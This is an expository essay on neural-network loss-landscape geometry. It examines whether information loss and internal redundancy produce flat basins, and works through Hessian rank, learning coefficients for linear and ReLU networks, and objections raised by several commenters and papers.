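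Suppose a network has 100 parameters, 5 before the layer and 95 after it. Its 20 training inputs produce only 2 different patterns of activations at the layer, with 10 inputs producing each pattern. The 5 rows of $G$ for the earlier parameters have a rank of at most 5. The 95 rows for the later parameters contain only 2 different columns, so their rank is at most 2. The rank of the whole matrix is therefore at most 7. At a perfect fit, the loss has zero curvature in at least 93 directions, compared with 80 for a network whose 20 gradients are all independent.

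We can get the same number without the matrix. If we hold the 5 earlier parameters fixed, the inputs keep producing the same 2 patterns. The 95 later parameters then must satisfy only 2 equations, one per pattern, which normally leaves a solution set of $95-2=93$ dimensions. This direct count is a useful check because it gives a lower limit on the dimension of the solution set, whereas the rank of $G$ gives only an upper limit.

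However, the collapsed network can produce only 2 different outputs, so it fits perfectly only if all 10 inputs in a group have the same correct output. That is normal in classification, where thousands of photographs share the label "cat". In regression, the correct outputs are often measurements, and even the slightest noise in them prevents a network that has merged its inputs from fitting perfectly. This agrees with the "generic" theorem, under which a tiny change to the data can return the solution set to its ordinary dimension.

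### Early loss and switched-off units

The number of parameters before the layer matters a lot. The table keeps the 100 parameters, 20 inputs and 2 patterns, and changes only the position of the layer.

| Parameters before the layer | Highest possible rank of $G$ | Guaranteed extra flat directions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 13 |
| 10 | 12 | 8 |
| 15 | 17 | 3 |
| 18 or more | 20 | 0 |

If 50 parameters come before the layer, the 20 gradients have enough early entries to be independent despite the collapse. The collapse still makes dependence more likely, since the gradients can differ only in those entries. But dependence is guaranteed only when there are more inputs than earlier parameters and patterns combined. Hebbar's condition for a single merged group is slightly too loose, because it requires only more inputs than earlier parameters. For example, with two inputs and one earlier parameter,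 the gradients could be (1, 1) and (2, 1), which are independent.

ReLU units can strengthen the effect. A ReLU unit passes on its input if that is positive and outputs zero otherwise. When a training input switches a unit off, small changes to the weights leading into the unit don't affect the network's output for that input. Neither do changes to the weights leading out of it, since those weights multiply zero. If an input switches off an entire layer, the gradient of the loss on that input is zero for every earlier parameter.

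In the case with 50 earlier parameters, suppose 10 of the 20 inputs switch off the whole layer. Their gradients are zero in all the early entries and identical in the late ones, so together they add at most 1 to the rank. The other 10 inputs add at most 10, so the rank is at most 11 instead of 20.

Switched-off units also make the collapse stable. In the $wx$ example, the inputs 1 and 2 share an activation only if $w$ is exactly zero. But a ReLU unit that is well below its threshold stays off when its weights change slightly, so the inputs stay merged throughout a region of parameter space.

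Suppose a network with one ReLU unit has output $v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(wx+b)+c$, and its training inputs are −3, −2, −1 and 1, with correct outputs 0, 0, 0 and 2. Four parameters and four inputs would ordinarily give isolated solutions, since $N-k=0$. One solution is $w=2$, $b=0$, $v=1$, $c=0$, where the unit is off for all three negative inputs. With the derivatives in the order $w, b, v, c$, each negative input has the gradient (0, 0, 0, 1), while the input 1 has the gradient (1, 1, 2, 1). The rank is therefore 2, which leaves two free directions. One comes from a symmetry that every ReLU network has, which here allows halving $w$ and doubling $v$ without changing the output. The other comes from the collapse of the three negative inputs to the same activation, 0. For example, lowering $w$ to 1.5 and raising $b$ to 0.5 keeps the unit off for those inputs and leaves the output on the input 1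 at 2.

### Small networks did not follow the prediction

In Hebbar's experiments on networks with about 20 parameters and 4 training points, neither the dimension of the solution set nor the complexity of the circuit predicted well which solution training would find. Hebbar had expected training to favour solution sets with more dimensions.

Further experiments on very small datasets went against the prediction more directly. The more parameters a network had relative to its data, the less often training ended at a solution whose Hessian had less than full rank (rank $k$). Hebbar guessed that larger networks have more of the less flat basins. As the networks grew, their behaviour on new inputs also became more consistent from run to run and approached a natural-looking function that no simple circuit could model, which left Hebbar "quite confused".

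These experiments are weak evidence about large networks, partly because information loss could add few flat directions. With 20 parameters and 4 training points, every ordinary solution already has 16 flat directions, and collapse can add at most 4. Hebbar also published no success rates, so it is unclear how badly the prediction failed.

Another commenter, Oliver Sourbut, suggested that the flattest solution sets might be so few that they contribute little volume in total. Hebbar had a similar explanation in mind, based on the ways of rearranging a network's neurons. Suppose a layer has 10 interchangeable units. A solution in which all 10 do different jobs exists in $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ arrangements. A solution with 2 working units and 8 idle ones exists in only $10\times 9=90$, about 40,000 times fewer. If each idle unit frees one direction, the flatter solution has more total volume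 only when a free direction is at least 3.8 times as wide as a constrained one, since $3.8^8$ is roughly 40,000. At a strict tolerance, where a free direction can be 100 times as wide, the flatter solution would have far more volume, but at a loose tolerance it could have less.

Hebbar thought the argument's most important omission was the number of separate solution sets, ahead of the basin's width in directions that are not flat and its distance from the origin. Bushnaq raised width in a comment, because the rank counts steep and gentle directions equally.

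A later paper, *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks Have a Favorable Loss Landscape* (2023), proves that in sufficiently wide networks, most patterns of active and inactive units give the Jacobian full rank. Low-rank regions are therefore the exception, which fits Hebbar's guess that less flat basins are more plentiful in larger networks.

But Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2024), in *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, found in experiments that rank decreases during training. The rank they measure is the "batch functional dimension", the number of dimensions in which the outputs on a fixed batch of inputs can vary as the parameters change. They prove that the pattern of active units almost always determines it. The two results are compatible, because counting patterns gives each one equal weight, regardless of how much of parameter space it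 covers or how often training reaches it. Hebbar's argument predicts the decrease in rank, but the experiments do not establish that the size of the solution sets causes it.

### Lost information or redundant data?

Shah restated the argument for a perceptron, a network whose output is the weighted sum $\theta\cdot x$. Each training example gives one linear equation in the $N$ weights. If all $k$ equations are independent, the solutions have $N-k$ dimensions. If 5 of them follow from the others, the solutions have $N-k+5$ dimensions, and 5 of the data points "didn't matter". Shah thought this was loosely like information loss. Another reader replied that it sounded more like redundant data, since examples that add no constraint carry no information for the network to lose. Shah agreed that calling it information loss was "kinda sketchy".

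This objection is correct for a perceptron. The behavioural gradient of $\theta\cdot x$ is the input $x$, whatever the weights are. Any redundancy therefore comes from the dataset, and the rank of $G$ is the same at every solution, so there is no flatter solution for training to favour.

With hidden layers, the rank can differ between solutions for the same dataset. The 20 inputs in the earlier example may all be independent, and one network could keep them apart while another merges them into 2 patterns. The merged network loses information, because each pattern could have come from any of 10 inputs. But it fits perfectly only if the discarded differences are irrelevant to the correct outputs, so it is fair to call them "redundant". Hebbar's claim depends on the network discarding this information, which can vary between solutions.

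### Does a low rank mean a larger solution set?

Becker-Kahn's main mathematical objection was that a low rank allows a large solution set without guaranteeing one. For example, a network might have two parameters, $x$ and $y$, and output $x^2+y^2$ on its only training input. If the correct output is 1, the solutions form a circle, which has one dimension, as expected for two parameters and one input. If the correct output is 0, the only solution is $x=y=0$. The gradient $(2x, 2y)$ is zero there, so $G$ has rank 0 and the formula allows a solution set of up to two dimensions. The actual set is a single point, which is smaller than the circle even though the rank is lower.

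Hebbar acknowledged in a footnote that the rank gives only an upper bound on the dimension of the solution set, but added that low rank often does lead to a larger solution set. This is usually right for merged inputs, because the later parameters can vary as long as they satisfy one equation per pattern. The basin in Becker-Kahn's example is also broader than the dimension of its solution set would imply. The loss is $(x^2+y^2)^2$, so the region with loss below $\epsilon$ is a disc of area $\pi\sqrt{\epsilon}$. The learning coefficient therefore gives one effective parameter, compared with zero based on the rank and two based on the dimension of the solution set.

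Becker-Kahn also doubted the reverse inference, that a low rank implies lost information. Hebbar answered that a low rank "strongly suggests" information loss without proving it, and asked for another plausible mechanism. A chain of two weights with output $w_1w_2x$ is another mechanism that produces a low rank. Its gradient with respect to the weights is $(w_2x, w_1x)$, so the gradients for the inputs 1, 2 and 3 are all multiples of $(w_2,w_1)$ and the rank is 1. Yet if $w_1$ is not zero, the three inputs produce different activations, from which one can recover each input exactly.

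A related worry was that the argument might be circular. Becker-Kahn noted that a function that cannot distinguish some points is constant on them, which is close to saying that its derivative is zero there. A sufficiently concrete definition of information loss might therefore just be another name for low rank.

Defining information loss as identical activations avoids most of this problem. Whether activations are identical depends on how they respond when the input changes and the parameters stay fixed, whereas the rank of $G$ depends on what happens when the parameters change. For example, the chain has a low rank without merging any inputs, and a network that merges inputs after 50 parameters can keep its full rank of 20. The link between the two is a substantive claim about layered networks, and it holds only under conditions such as those in the table.

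### More data than parameters

Becker-Kahn pointed out that datasets often have many more examples than the network has parameters. $N-k$ is then negative, so one would not expect a perfect solution to exist. Becker-Kahn suggested instead picturing a $k$-dimensional space in which each point is a full list of outputs. Varying the network's parameters traces out a surface of at most $N$ dimensions in that space. Hebbar agreed that the argument covered only networks with more parameters than examples, and regretted not saying so at the start.

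*The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* describes neural networks as usually overparameterized, with orders of magnitude more parameters than data points. Whether this is true depends on how one counts. If a network with a billion parameters assigns a separate score to each of 50,000 possible next words, $N-bk$ falls to zero after only 20,000 predictions.

This objection rules out the ordinary count of $N-k$ as a baseline, but merging inputs still lowers the rank. Suppose the network with 100 parameters had 1,000 training inputs instead of 20 and still merged them into 2 patterns, with only 5 parameters acting before the merge. The rank would still be at most 7, and the solution set would still have about 93 dimensions, provided that two different outputs were enough to fit all 1,000 examples. This perfect fit is the harder condition to meet, and without it the Hessian can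 have curvature that $G$ does not capture.

The argument also rests on the assumption that training ends when the training loss reaches zero, so Hebbar did not expect it to explain grokking, in which a network starts to generalize long after it has fitted its training data. The size of a solution set also doesn't determine how a network behaves on new inputs, because settings that all agree on the training inputs can differ wildly on inputs very close to those.

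### Does the argument use anything specific to neural networks?

Becker-Kahn thought the written argument amounted to a few lines of calculus that hold for almost any smooth function. For example, the result about $N-k$ dimensions is a standard fact called the submersion theorem. Becker-Kahn did not expect facts this general to lead to a significant discovery about deep learning. A stronger argument would have to rely on random initialization, gradient descent or the structure of the layers.

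Hebbar accepted this about the written part of the post, describing it as groundwork for a claim about ReLU networks in an accompanying video. The step about merged inputs does use the structure of the layers, since it assumes that every later computation depends on the input only through the activations at one layer. But it uses nothing about initialization or gradient descent, so it shows which solutions are flat, not that training reaches them.

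Transformers add each layer's input to its output, so information that one component drops can still reach later layers. Two inputs therefore count as merged only if everything the later layers receive is the same for both.

### Exact collapse and near-collapse

Language models seem not to merge different inputs exactly. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) concludes that different prompts lead to different hidden states, the vectors of activations inside the model, so the prompt can in principle be recovered from them. If so, a language model never fully discards the difference between two prompts, and the strict version of Hebbar's argument does not apply. Bushnaq and colleagues show that some parameters can still be free, because activations can be linearly dependent without any two being equal.

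Two prompts can still have hidden states that are almost the same, and near-collapse also broadens a basin. Suppose a network has two parameters and two training inputs, with behavioural gradients (1, 0) and (1, $\delta$). If $u$ and $v$ are the distances of the parameters from a perfect solution, the loss is approximately

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}u^2+\tfrac{1}{2}(u+\delta v)^2.$$

The rank is 2 unless $\delta$ is zero, but the basin is an ellipse whose area, $2\pi\epsilon/\delta$, grows as the gradients become more alike. At a tolerance of 0.0001, the area is about 0.0006 for $\delta=1$ and 0.006 for $\delta=0.1$. For $\delta=0.01$, the ellipse would extend to $v=2$, so if the parameters range only from −1 to 1, $v$ can take any value in its range and behaves like a free direction at this tolerance.

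Unlike the rank, the determinant of the Hessian (the product of the curvatures) captures this difference. Here it equals $\delta^2$, and the area of the basin is inversely proportional to the square root of the determinant. If any direction is exactly flat, the determinant is zero and the formula gives an infinite volume, so one has to add a small constant to every curvature first, which weight decay does.

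Near-collapse gives a weaker advantage than exact collapse. Once the whole ellipse fits within the parameters' range, lowering the tolerance shrinks the basins for $\delta=0.1$ and $\delta=1$ at the same rate, so the $\delta=0.1$ basin stays ten times larger. With exact collapse, the advantage would keep growing as the tolerance fell. Bushnaq proposed a similarly graded relation in a comment on Hebbar's post. He expected that the less information a network has to distinguish its data points, the broader the main directions of its Hessian will tend to be.

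Hebbar later concluded that the original post had not held up well and that its precise claim was not relevant to practical networks. Hebbar thought an approximate form, with something like a low determinant instead of a low rank, seemed salvageable, but considered even that "of dubious value", having since found better ways to frame the problem.

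## How many parameters does each kind of internal redundancy free?

Hebbar's matrix $G$ has one column per training input and one row per parameter. Hebbar compared the columns, to see whether two inputs place the same demand on the parameters. Three months later, CallumMcDougall, Avery and Lucius Bushnaq (2022), in *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features*, compared the rows. The row for a parameter lists how much a small change in that parameter would change the output on each training input. At a perfect fit under squared error the Hessian is proportional to $GG^\top$, so its entry for parameters $j$ and $k$ is proportional to

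$$\sum_x \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial \theta_j}\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial \theta_k},$$

which is the inner product of the two rows. They call the rows features, and two features are orthogonal if this sum is zero.

Their example is a network with output $\theta_0+\theta_1x+\theta_2\cos x$, whose features are the functions 1, $x$ and $\cos x$. If the training inputs are 0, $2\pi$ and $4\pi$, the cosine is always 1. The features 1 and $\cos x$ then coincide, so raising $\theta_0$ and lowering $\theta_2$ by the same amount doesn't change the loss, which gives one free direction. If the inputs are −0.1, 0 and 0.1, the cosine varies only between 0.995 and 1. No direction is exactly free, but the widest direction of the basin is about 850 times as wide as the narrowest. With inputs of −1, 0 and 1, this ratio falls to about 7.

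Replacing the feature $x$ by $10x$ would make the basin ten times narrower along $\theta_1$. So to second order, the breadth of a basin depends on how many independent features the network has and how large they are. CallumMcDougall and colleagues connect this to Hebbar's argument by noting that features that depend on the same parts of the input are more likely to be linearly dependent.

A commenter, carboniferous_umbraculum, objected that the post never defined "feature" and in effect used it for any entry of the derivative. The example was also unusually simple because its output is linear in the parameters, whereas in a network with several layers the derivatives change as the parameters change. Bushnaq replied that "feature" means what interpretability researchers mean by it, a function from the input to the activation of some neurons or of a linear combination of them.

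These two definitions can disagree. In the chain $w_1w_2x$, the derivative with respect to $w_1$ is $w_2x$, which is zero when $w_2$ is zero, even though $w_1$ still multiplies the activation $x$. The theorem concerns derivatives, so it applies to features in Bushnaq's sense only where the two definitions agree. Bushnaq described the result as "a suggestive hint" that inner products are the right way to measure independence.

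### Splitting the derivative in two

Bushnaq and colleagues later did without the contested word by factoring each derivative. Let $W_{ij}$ be the weight from unit $j$ in one layer to unit $i$ in the next, $a_j$ the activation of unit $j$, and $p_i$ the total input that unit $i$ receives before it applies its activation function. Then

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial W_{ij}}=\frac{\partial f}{\partial p_i}\,a_j.$$

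The first factor, the Jacobian, measures how sensitive the output is to unit $i$'s total input. If either the activations or the Jacobians are linearly dependent over the training data, the derivatives are too, and the Hessian has directions of zero curvature.

They use the behavioral loss, so their effective parameter count is at least as high as one based on the training loss. They derive their counts for fully connected networks and do not expect their three sources of freedom to be a complete list.

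### Activations that span too few dimensions

Suppose three units in a layer satisfy $a_3=a_1+a_2$ on every training input. A unit in the next layer receives $w_1a_1+w_2a_2+w_3a_3$ from them. Raising $w_1$ and $w_2$ by some amount and lowering $w_3$ by the same amount leaves this total unchanged. We can do this separately for each unit in the next layer, so one linear relation among the activations frees as many parameters as the next layer has units.

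If a layer has width $d$, its activations span $s$ dimensions over the training data, and the next layer has $d'$ units, the number of free parameters is $(d-s)d'$. With two layers of width 10 and activations that span 6 dimensions, this is $4\times10=40$ of the 100 weights between them. (A bias counts as a weight from an extra unit whose activation is always 1. A unit that happens to be constant on the training data is therefore redundant, because the bias can do its job.)

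Moving the weights along these free directions leaves the total input exactly unchanged, however far they move, because the total input is a linear function of the weights. We can also use this freedom to delete weights. In the three-unit example, adding $w_3$ to both $w_1$ and $w_2$ lets us set $w_3$ to zero. In the width-10 example, the same procedure disconnects four units from the next layer and sets 40 weights to zero without changing the network's outputs on the training data.

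Twenty inputs can have twenty different activation patterns that all lie in the same six dimensions, so the network can free weights without merging any inputs. Merging inputs is a more drastic way to free weights. If the twenty inputs produce only two patterns, the activations span at most two dimensions, and at least 80 of the 100 weights are free.

A free weight can still affect the network's outputs on inputs outside the training set. If a new input produces activations with $a_3\neq a_1+a_2$, different settings of the free weights give different outputs. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that weight decay removes much of this ambiguity. It pushes the weights attached to an unused direction towards zero, so a new input's component in that direction has little effect.

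### Jacobians that span too few dimensions

The output can also be insensitive to some combination of total inputs. Suppose the rest of a network uses two linear units only through their difference. Raising both total inputs by the same amount doesn't change the output. Each unit in the previous layer can produce this change through its weights to those two units, so there is one flat direction per unit in the previous layer. If the Jacobians at a layer of 10 units span only 7 dimensions, and 10 units feed that layer, the 3 missing dimensions give the Hessian 30 flat directions.

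The flat directions in this example are truly free, but flat directions need not be, because a zero Jacobian means only that small changes have no effect to first order. For instance, suppose a unit squares its total input, so that the network's output is $(wx)^2$, and the correct output is 0. The Jacobian and the Hessian are both zero at the solution $w=0$, yet any change in $w$ alters the output. The loss grows like $w^4$, which gives an effective count of one half.

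Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this difference between their first two sources. Activations enter the next layer's total input linearly, so there are no higher-order terms. Everything after that layer is generally nonlinear, and the Jacobian omits the nonlinear part.

### ReLU units that switch together

Some of the freedom in the parameters comes from the way a layer's units switch on and off. Two ReLU units are synchronized if they are on for exactly the same training inputs. On those inputs, each unit outputs its total input unchanged, so the pair behaves like a small linear layer that switches on and off as a whole.

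Suppose the units have activations $h_1$ and $h_2$ and outgoing weights $v_1$ and $v_2$. We can change the first unit's incoming weights so that it computes $h_1+ch_2$ for some positive $c$, and then correct for this by lowering $v_2$ by $cv_1$:

$$v_1(h_1+ch_2)+(v_2-cv_1)h_2=v_1h_1+v_2h_2.$$

If the two units were on for different inputs, the first unit could not compute this sum, because the ReLU of a sum is generally not the sum of the ReLUs. We can also mix the first unit into the second, and we can rescale each unit by making its incoming weights larger and its outgoing weights smaller. The two mixings and two rescalings give four free directions for a block of two units, and a block of $m$ units has $m^2$.

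In a network with 10 inputs, one hidden layer of 10 ReLU units, 10 outputs, no biases and two full-rank weight matrices, the number of parameters freed depends on the blocks.

| How the ten units switch | Free directions | Constrained parameters, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| All differently | 10 | 190 |
| In five pairs | 20 | 180 |
| In two blocks of five | 50 | 150 |
| All together | 100 | 100 |

*Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) proves a formula for ReLU networks with one hidden layer that treats each group of units as a separate linear network and adds up their learning coefficients. Without biases, the formula gives the same totals. The ten directions in the first row are only the rescalings that every ReLU network has, so they give no solution an advantage over another. In the last row, the hidden layer is effectively linear, so only the product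 of the two matrices matters, and that product has 100 entries. By this count, inserting a linear layer into a network adds no effective parameters.

Attention heads in a transformer work similarly, but what matters is the pattern of positions a head attends to instead of the on-off pattern. If two heads with internal width 64 always attend to the same positions, they have $2\times64^2=8{,}192$ free directions beyond those that every pair of heads has.

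If we add the three counts, we may include the same direction more than once. Bushnaq and colleagues correct for this by replacing the size of a block with the number of dimensions that its units' total inputs span. A block of ten units whose total inputs span six dimensions then adds 36 directions instead of 100. They also use these counts to argue that networks made of weakly interacting modules have more free directions.

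### Redundancy that is only approximate

Activations in a trained network are never exactly dependent, and few ReLU units switch on for exactly the same inputs. If we required exact redundancy, every count above would be close to zero, apart from the rescalings. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore count free parameters at a finite loss tolerance. One of their reasons is that a network after finite training contains noise as well as the algorithm it has learned. For instance, removing certain parts of a small transformer trained on modular addition improved its loss.

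To see how the tolerance enters, split a layer's activations into their principal components, the orthogonal directions in which they vary. Let $\sigma$ be the typical size of one component over the training data. Moving a weight attached to it by $t$ changes the next unit's total input by about $\sigma t$. If the output responds to that input with a slope of about 1, the loss rises by about $\sigma^2t^2$, so the weight can move by

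$$t\approx\frac{\sqrt{\epsilon}}{\sigma}$$

before the loss reaches the tolerance $\epsilon$. When $\sigma$ is below $\sqrt\epsilon$, this distance is more than 1. If the weights themselves have a size of about 1, the component might as well be absent.

Take two layers of width 10. Suppose six components of the first layer's activations have size 1, two have size 0.03 and two have size 0.003.

| Tolerance $\epsilon$ | Smallest component that counts | Dimensions spanned | Weights freed, of 100 |
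|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 6 | 40 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 8 | 20 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 10 | 0 |

Approximate synchronization works the same way. If two units differ on one training input in 10,000, and mixing them changes the output by about 1 on that input, the average squared error rises by about 0.0001. The two units count as one block at any tolerance looser than that.

The table shows how much the number of free parameters depends on the cutoff. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest choosing the cutoff to suit the question. Someone comparing networks trained from different random seeds, for example, might set the tolerance near the variation between seeds. According to a more optimistic comment under *Why I stopped being into basin broadness*, networks already follow the predictions of the zero-tolerance limit at about 200 examples. That cannot be true of every network. In the table's example,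 200 examples correspond to a tolerance of 0.005, at which 40 weights are free, and the number falls to 20 and then to 0 with more data.

### A case with an exact answer

To test this kind of counting, we need a network whose effective parameter count is known exactly. Linear networks, which have no activation functions, are the main example. Kurumadani (2024), in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points*, credits Aoyagi and Watanabe with finding exact values for the two-layer case in 2005.

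A linear network with 10 inputs, 10 hidden units and 10 outputs computes $W_2W_1x$, where each matrix is 10 by 10, so it has 200 parameters. If the correct map has rank 5, its output depends on only five independent combinations of the ten inputs, and the network has to discard the other five. It can do so in the first matrix, in the second, or partly in each.

Aoyagi gives the formula for any number of layers. With two layers, we subtract the rank $r=5$ from each of the three widths, which leaves 5, 5 and 5, with a sum of 15. All three enter the formula here, so a quantity $\ell$, one less than their number, is 2. Another quantity $a$, which corrects for the sum not dividing evenly by $\ell$, is 1. The learning coefficient is then

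$$\lambda=\frac{-5^2+5(10+10)}{2}+\frac{a(\ell-a)}{4\ell}+\frac{15^2}{4\ell}-\frac{5^2+5^2+5^2}{4}$$

$$=37.5+0.125+28.125-18.75=47,$$

which makes the effective parameter count 94.

*Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi, 2024) studies the sets of matrices that multiply to a given matrix, and one of its examples shows where this number comes from. The example is the set of pairs of 2-by-2 matrices with $BA=0$, which has three parts. One part has $A=0$ and another has $B=0$, and each takes four conditions. In the third, both matrices have rank at most 1 and $B$ sends every output of $A$ to zero. This takes only three conditions, so the third part is the largest.

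The rank-5 problem contains a larger version of the same puzzle. Getting the five useful combinations right and keeping them separate from the rest takes 75 conditions. This leaves a spare 5-by-5 block $A$ in the first matrix and a spare 5-by-5 block $B$ in the second, which must satisfy $BA=0$. Reducing $A$ to rank $q$ takes $(5-q)^2$ conditions, and making $B$ cancel the output of $A$ takes $5q$ more. For $q$ from 0 to 5, the totals are 25, 21, 19, 19, 21 and 25. The smallest is 19, which brings the count for the whole problem to $75+19=94$ conditions.

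Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi prove that counting conditions like this gives the effective parameter count in linear networks, which they call "mildly singular". For other losses it gives only an upper limit. In the square-output example above, the solution set is a single point in one dimension, which takes one condition, but the effective count is one half.

### Where the linear network loses information

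The count of 94 is the lowest among all the perfect solutions. To find the count near a particular solution, we repeat the calculation with the ranks of $W_1$ and $W_2$ at that solution. *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps* (Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann, 2021) gives the rank of the Hessian at a perfect fit as $10r_1+10r_2-r_1r_2$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the ranks of the two matrices.

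| Rank of $W_1$ | Rank of $W_2$ | Hessian rank | Effective parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| 9 | 5 | 95 | 96 |
| 8 | 5 | 90 | 94 |
| 7 | 8 | 94 | 94 |
| 5 | 5 | 75 | 94 |

The network in the first row discards all the irrelevant information in its first matrix, while the one in the second row keeps everything until the last matrix. Both solutions constrain 100 parameters, so discarding information early does not by itself free more parameters. When $W_1$ discards the information, the hidden activations span only five dimensions, which frees 50 weights in $W_2$. When $W_1$ keeps all of it, $W_2$ has to ignore five dimensions of its input, which frees 50 weights in $W_1$. In both cases, the other 50 free directions come from mixing hidden units.

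The effective parameter count falls only when both matrices have spare room. It is 94 whenever both ranks are between 5 and 8. Ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor, a Bayesian learner with 1,000 examples would favour a solution with 94 effective parameters over one with 100 by about a billion to one. In this network, early loss helps only if the second matrix is also unresponsive to some of the dimensions that the first has emptied, whereas Hebbar's argument implies that early loss alone should help.

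This symmetry between early and late loss is partly due to the equal widths and the absence of activation functions. In a ReLU network, the information a layer discards can also affect which later units activate. So the linear case disproves the claim that early information loss always frees parameters, but it does not rule out an advantage for early loss in other architectures.

### Why the Hessian rank is too low

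The gap between the number of flat directions and the dimension of the solution set is largest in the last row of the table. With both ranks at 5, the Hessian has 125 flat directions out of 200, but the solutions near that point form a set of at most 106 dimensions. The spare blocks $A$ and $B$ are both zero there. We can change either block freely while the other stays at zero, so the Hessian is flat in all 50 of their entries. If we change both at once, their product usually stops being zero and the output is wrong. The cross-shaped loss $w_1^2w_2^2$ behaves the same way, with a single weight in place of each block.

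The three counts from Bushnaq and colleagues give the same number as the Hessian at this point. Five missing activation dimensions free 50 weights, five missing Jacobian dimensions free another 50, and mixing units within a five-dimensional block frees 25 more. That leaves 75 constrained parameters, 19 fewer than the correct 94. Their warning about Jacobians covers this case, and they refer readers to Aoyagi's work, which treats linear networks more fully.

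The squared block count also has a smaller problem. In a two-layer linear network, the number of extra directions from mixing units is the product of the two ranks, $r_1r_2$. Squaring the dimension of the hidden layer's total inputs gives the same answer only when the ranks are equal. For example, the true number is 50 whether the ranks are 5 and 10 or 10 and 5, but squaring gives 25 in the first case and 100 in the second.

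Singh and colleagues nevertheless call the rank of the Hessian a natural measure of the effective number of parameters, and *A Teacher-Student Perspective on the Dynamics of Learning Near the Optimal Point* (2025) uses it that way for linear networks with a single output. With 10 inputs and 10 hidden units, such a network has 110 parameters. For a randomly generated target, its Hessian at the solution has 10 positive eigenvalues, one for each input. Aoyagi's formula also gives 10. The two measures agree because a nonzero map to a single output already has the highest possible rank. It therefore leaves no spare outputs, unlike the rank-5 map to ten outputs, and so there is no condition of the form $BA=0$.

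In general, the Hessian rank is only a lower bound on the effective parameter count, so using it as the count makes solutions with much unused capacity look broader than they are. This affects the reuse claim because a network that shares one subroutine may have spare blocks where the other copies would have been. If those blocks are in consecutive layers and are all zero, the Hessian is flat in all their weights, even though changing those weights together can raise the loss.

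### More layers, fewer effective parameters

The formula also gives the effect of depth. For a rank-5 map and layers of width 10, the lowest effective counts are as follows.

| Layers | Parameters | Effective parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 94 |
| 3 | 300 | 92 |
| 4 | 400 | 91 |
| 5 | 500 | 90 |

Further layers leave the count at 90. All these networks can compute exactly the same functions, so the reduction comes entirely from how they represent those functions. More layers provide more places to cancel the five unwanted dimensions, and the conditions for doing so become slightly easier to meet. But 75 of the conditions concern the five useful combinations, and adding layers does not change those.

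Such numbers can rarely be computed exactly. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) provides an algorithm for polynomial losses with two parameters, and notes that researchers who estimate the coefficients of parts of a transformer have no exact values to compare them with. Linear networks provide some exact values for comparison. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, used them to test five methods of estimating the coefficient by random sampling, on models with up to about 100 million parameters. A version of Langevin sampling that adapts its step size to each parameter did best. Good performance on linear networks is encouraging, but real networks may have more complicated singularities, so an estimator that does well on this test could still fail on them.

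### Rescaling the weights

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* (2017), Laurent Dinh and colleagues raised a more basic objection to measuring flatness. Rescaling the weights of a ReLU network can move it to a much sharper point of the loss without changing the function it computes. It is therefore hard to see how flatness could explain how well that function generalizes.

Suppose the two-weight chain outputs $w_1w_2$ on the only training input, and the correct output is 1. At any solution, the loss has one nonzero curvature, $2(w_1^2+w_2^2)$. This is 4 at $w_1=w_2=1$ and about 20,000 at $w_1=100$ and $w_2=0.01$. The basin is therefore about 70 times narrower in the curved direction at the second solution, even though the network computes the same function.

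Rescaling changes the size of the features, as CallumMcDougall and colleagues use the term, but not how many are independent. At both points, the Hessian has rank 1 and the effective parameter count is 1. Graziani notes more generally that the learning coefficient inside the parameter region stays the same under any smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse. The objection therefore affects the constant $c$ in the volume formula but not the exponent.

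At a finite tolerance the constant still matters, and a fixed prior helps. Suppose the prior draws each weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The prior density at the sharp point (100, 0.01) is lower than at (1, 1) by a factor of about $10^{2171}$, so the sharp point contributes almost nothing to the volume. Both points lie on the curve $w_1w_2=1$ and represent the same function, whose volume is the prior probability of the whole region around that curve. Rescaling the network moves the weights along the curve without changing that total.

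The prior has to represent the same distribution when the coordinates change. If $w=u^3$, for example, the loss $w^2$ becomes $u^6$, and a uniform prior over $w$ becomes a density over $u$ proportional to $u^2$, which is zero at the solution. Aoyagi's general definition includes this density and gives a coefficient of $(2+1)/6=1/2$, the same as in the original coordinates. A uniform prior over $u$ would instead give 1/6.

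This answer to Dinh and colleagues makes the volume well defined, but only relative to a prior. If $w_1$ were instead drawn with a standard deviation of 100 and $w_2$ with one of 0.01, the point (100, 0.01) would be typical and (1, 1) would have almost no probability. For neural networks, a natural prior is the distribution of initial weights, which Scherlis and Belrose use in their volume estimates. But two standard initializations of the same architecture can give different volumes for the same function, even when they give the same effective parameter count.

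## Are reuse and information loss the same thing?

A network that does all its adding with one adder has free directions, and so does a network that throws away most of its input, but this doesn't make reuse and information loss the same property. For a while, Hebbar came close to equating them. After giving up the idea that simple circuits cause flat basins directly, Hebbar thought the two went together because simple circuits also tended to lose information. Experiments then weakened the case for that link, and Hebbar, still very uncertain, came to see circuit complexity as only loosely connected to information loss or to flatness.

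Reuse and information loss can affect the matrix $G$ of behavioural gradients differently. $G$ has one row per parameter and one column per training input, and its rank cannot exceed the number of nonzero rows or the number of distinct columns. With reuse, the parameters of an unused copy have no effect on any output, so their rows are all zeros. Information loss instead makes columns more alike, because inputs that have merged share the same entries for every later parameter.

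Suppose one step of a network with a single output has $D$ working parameters and receives $P$ distinct activation patterns. That step then adds at most

$$\min(D,\,P)$$

to the rank. Reuse keeps $D$ small however many inputs pass through, and information loss keeps $P$ small however many parameters come afterwards.

### Three small networks

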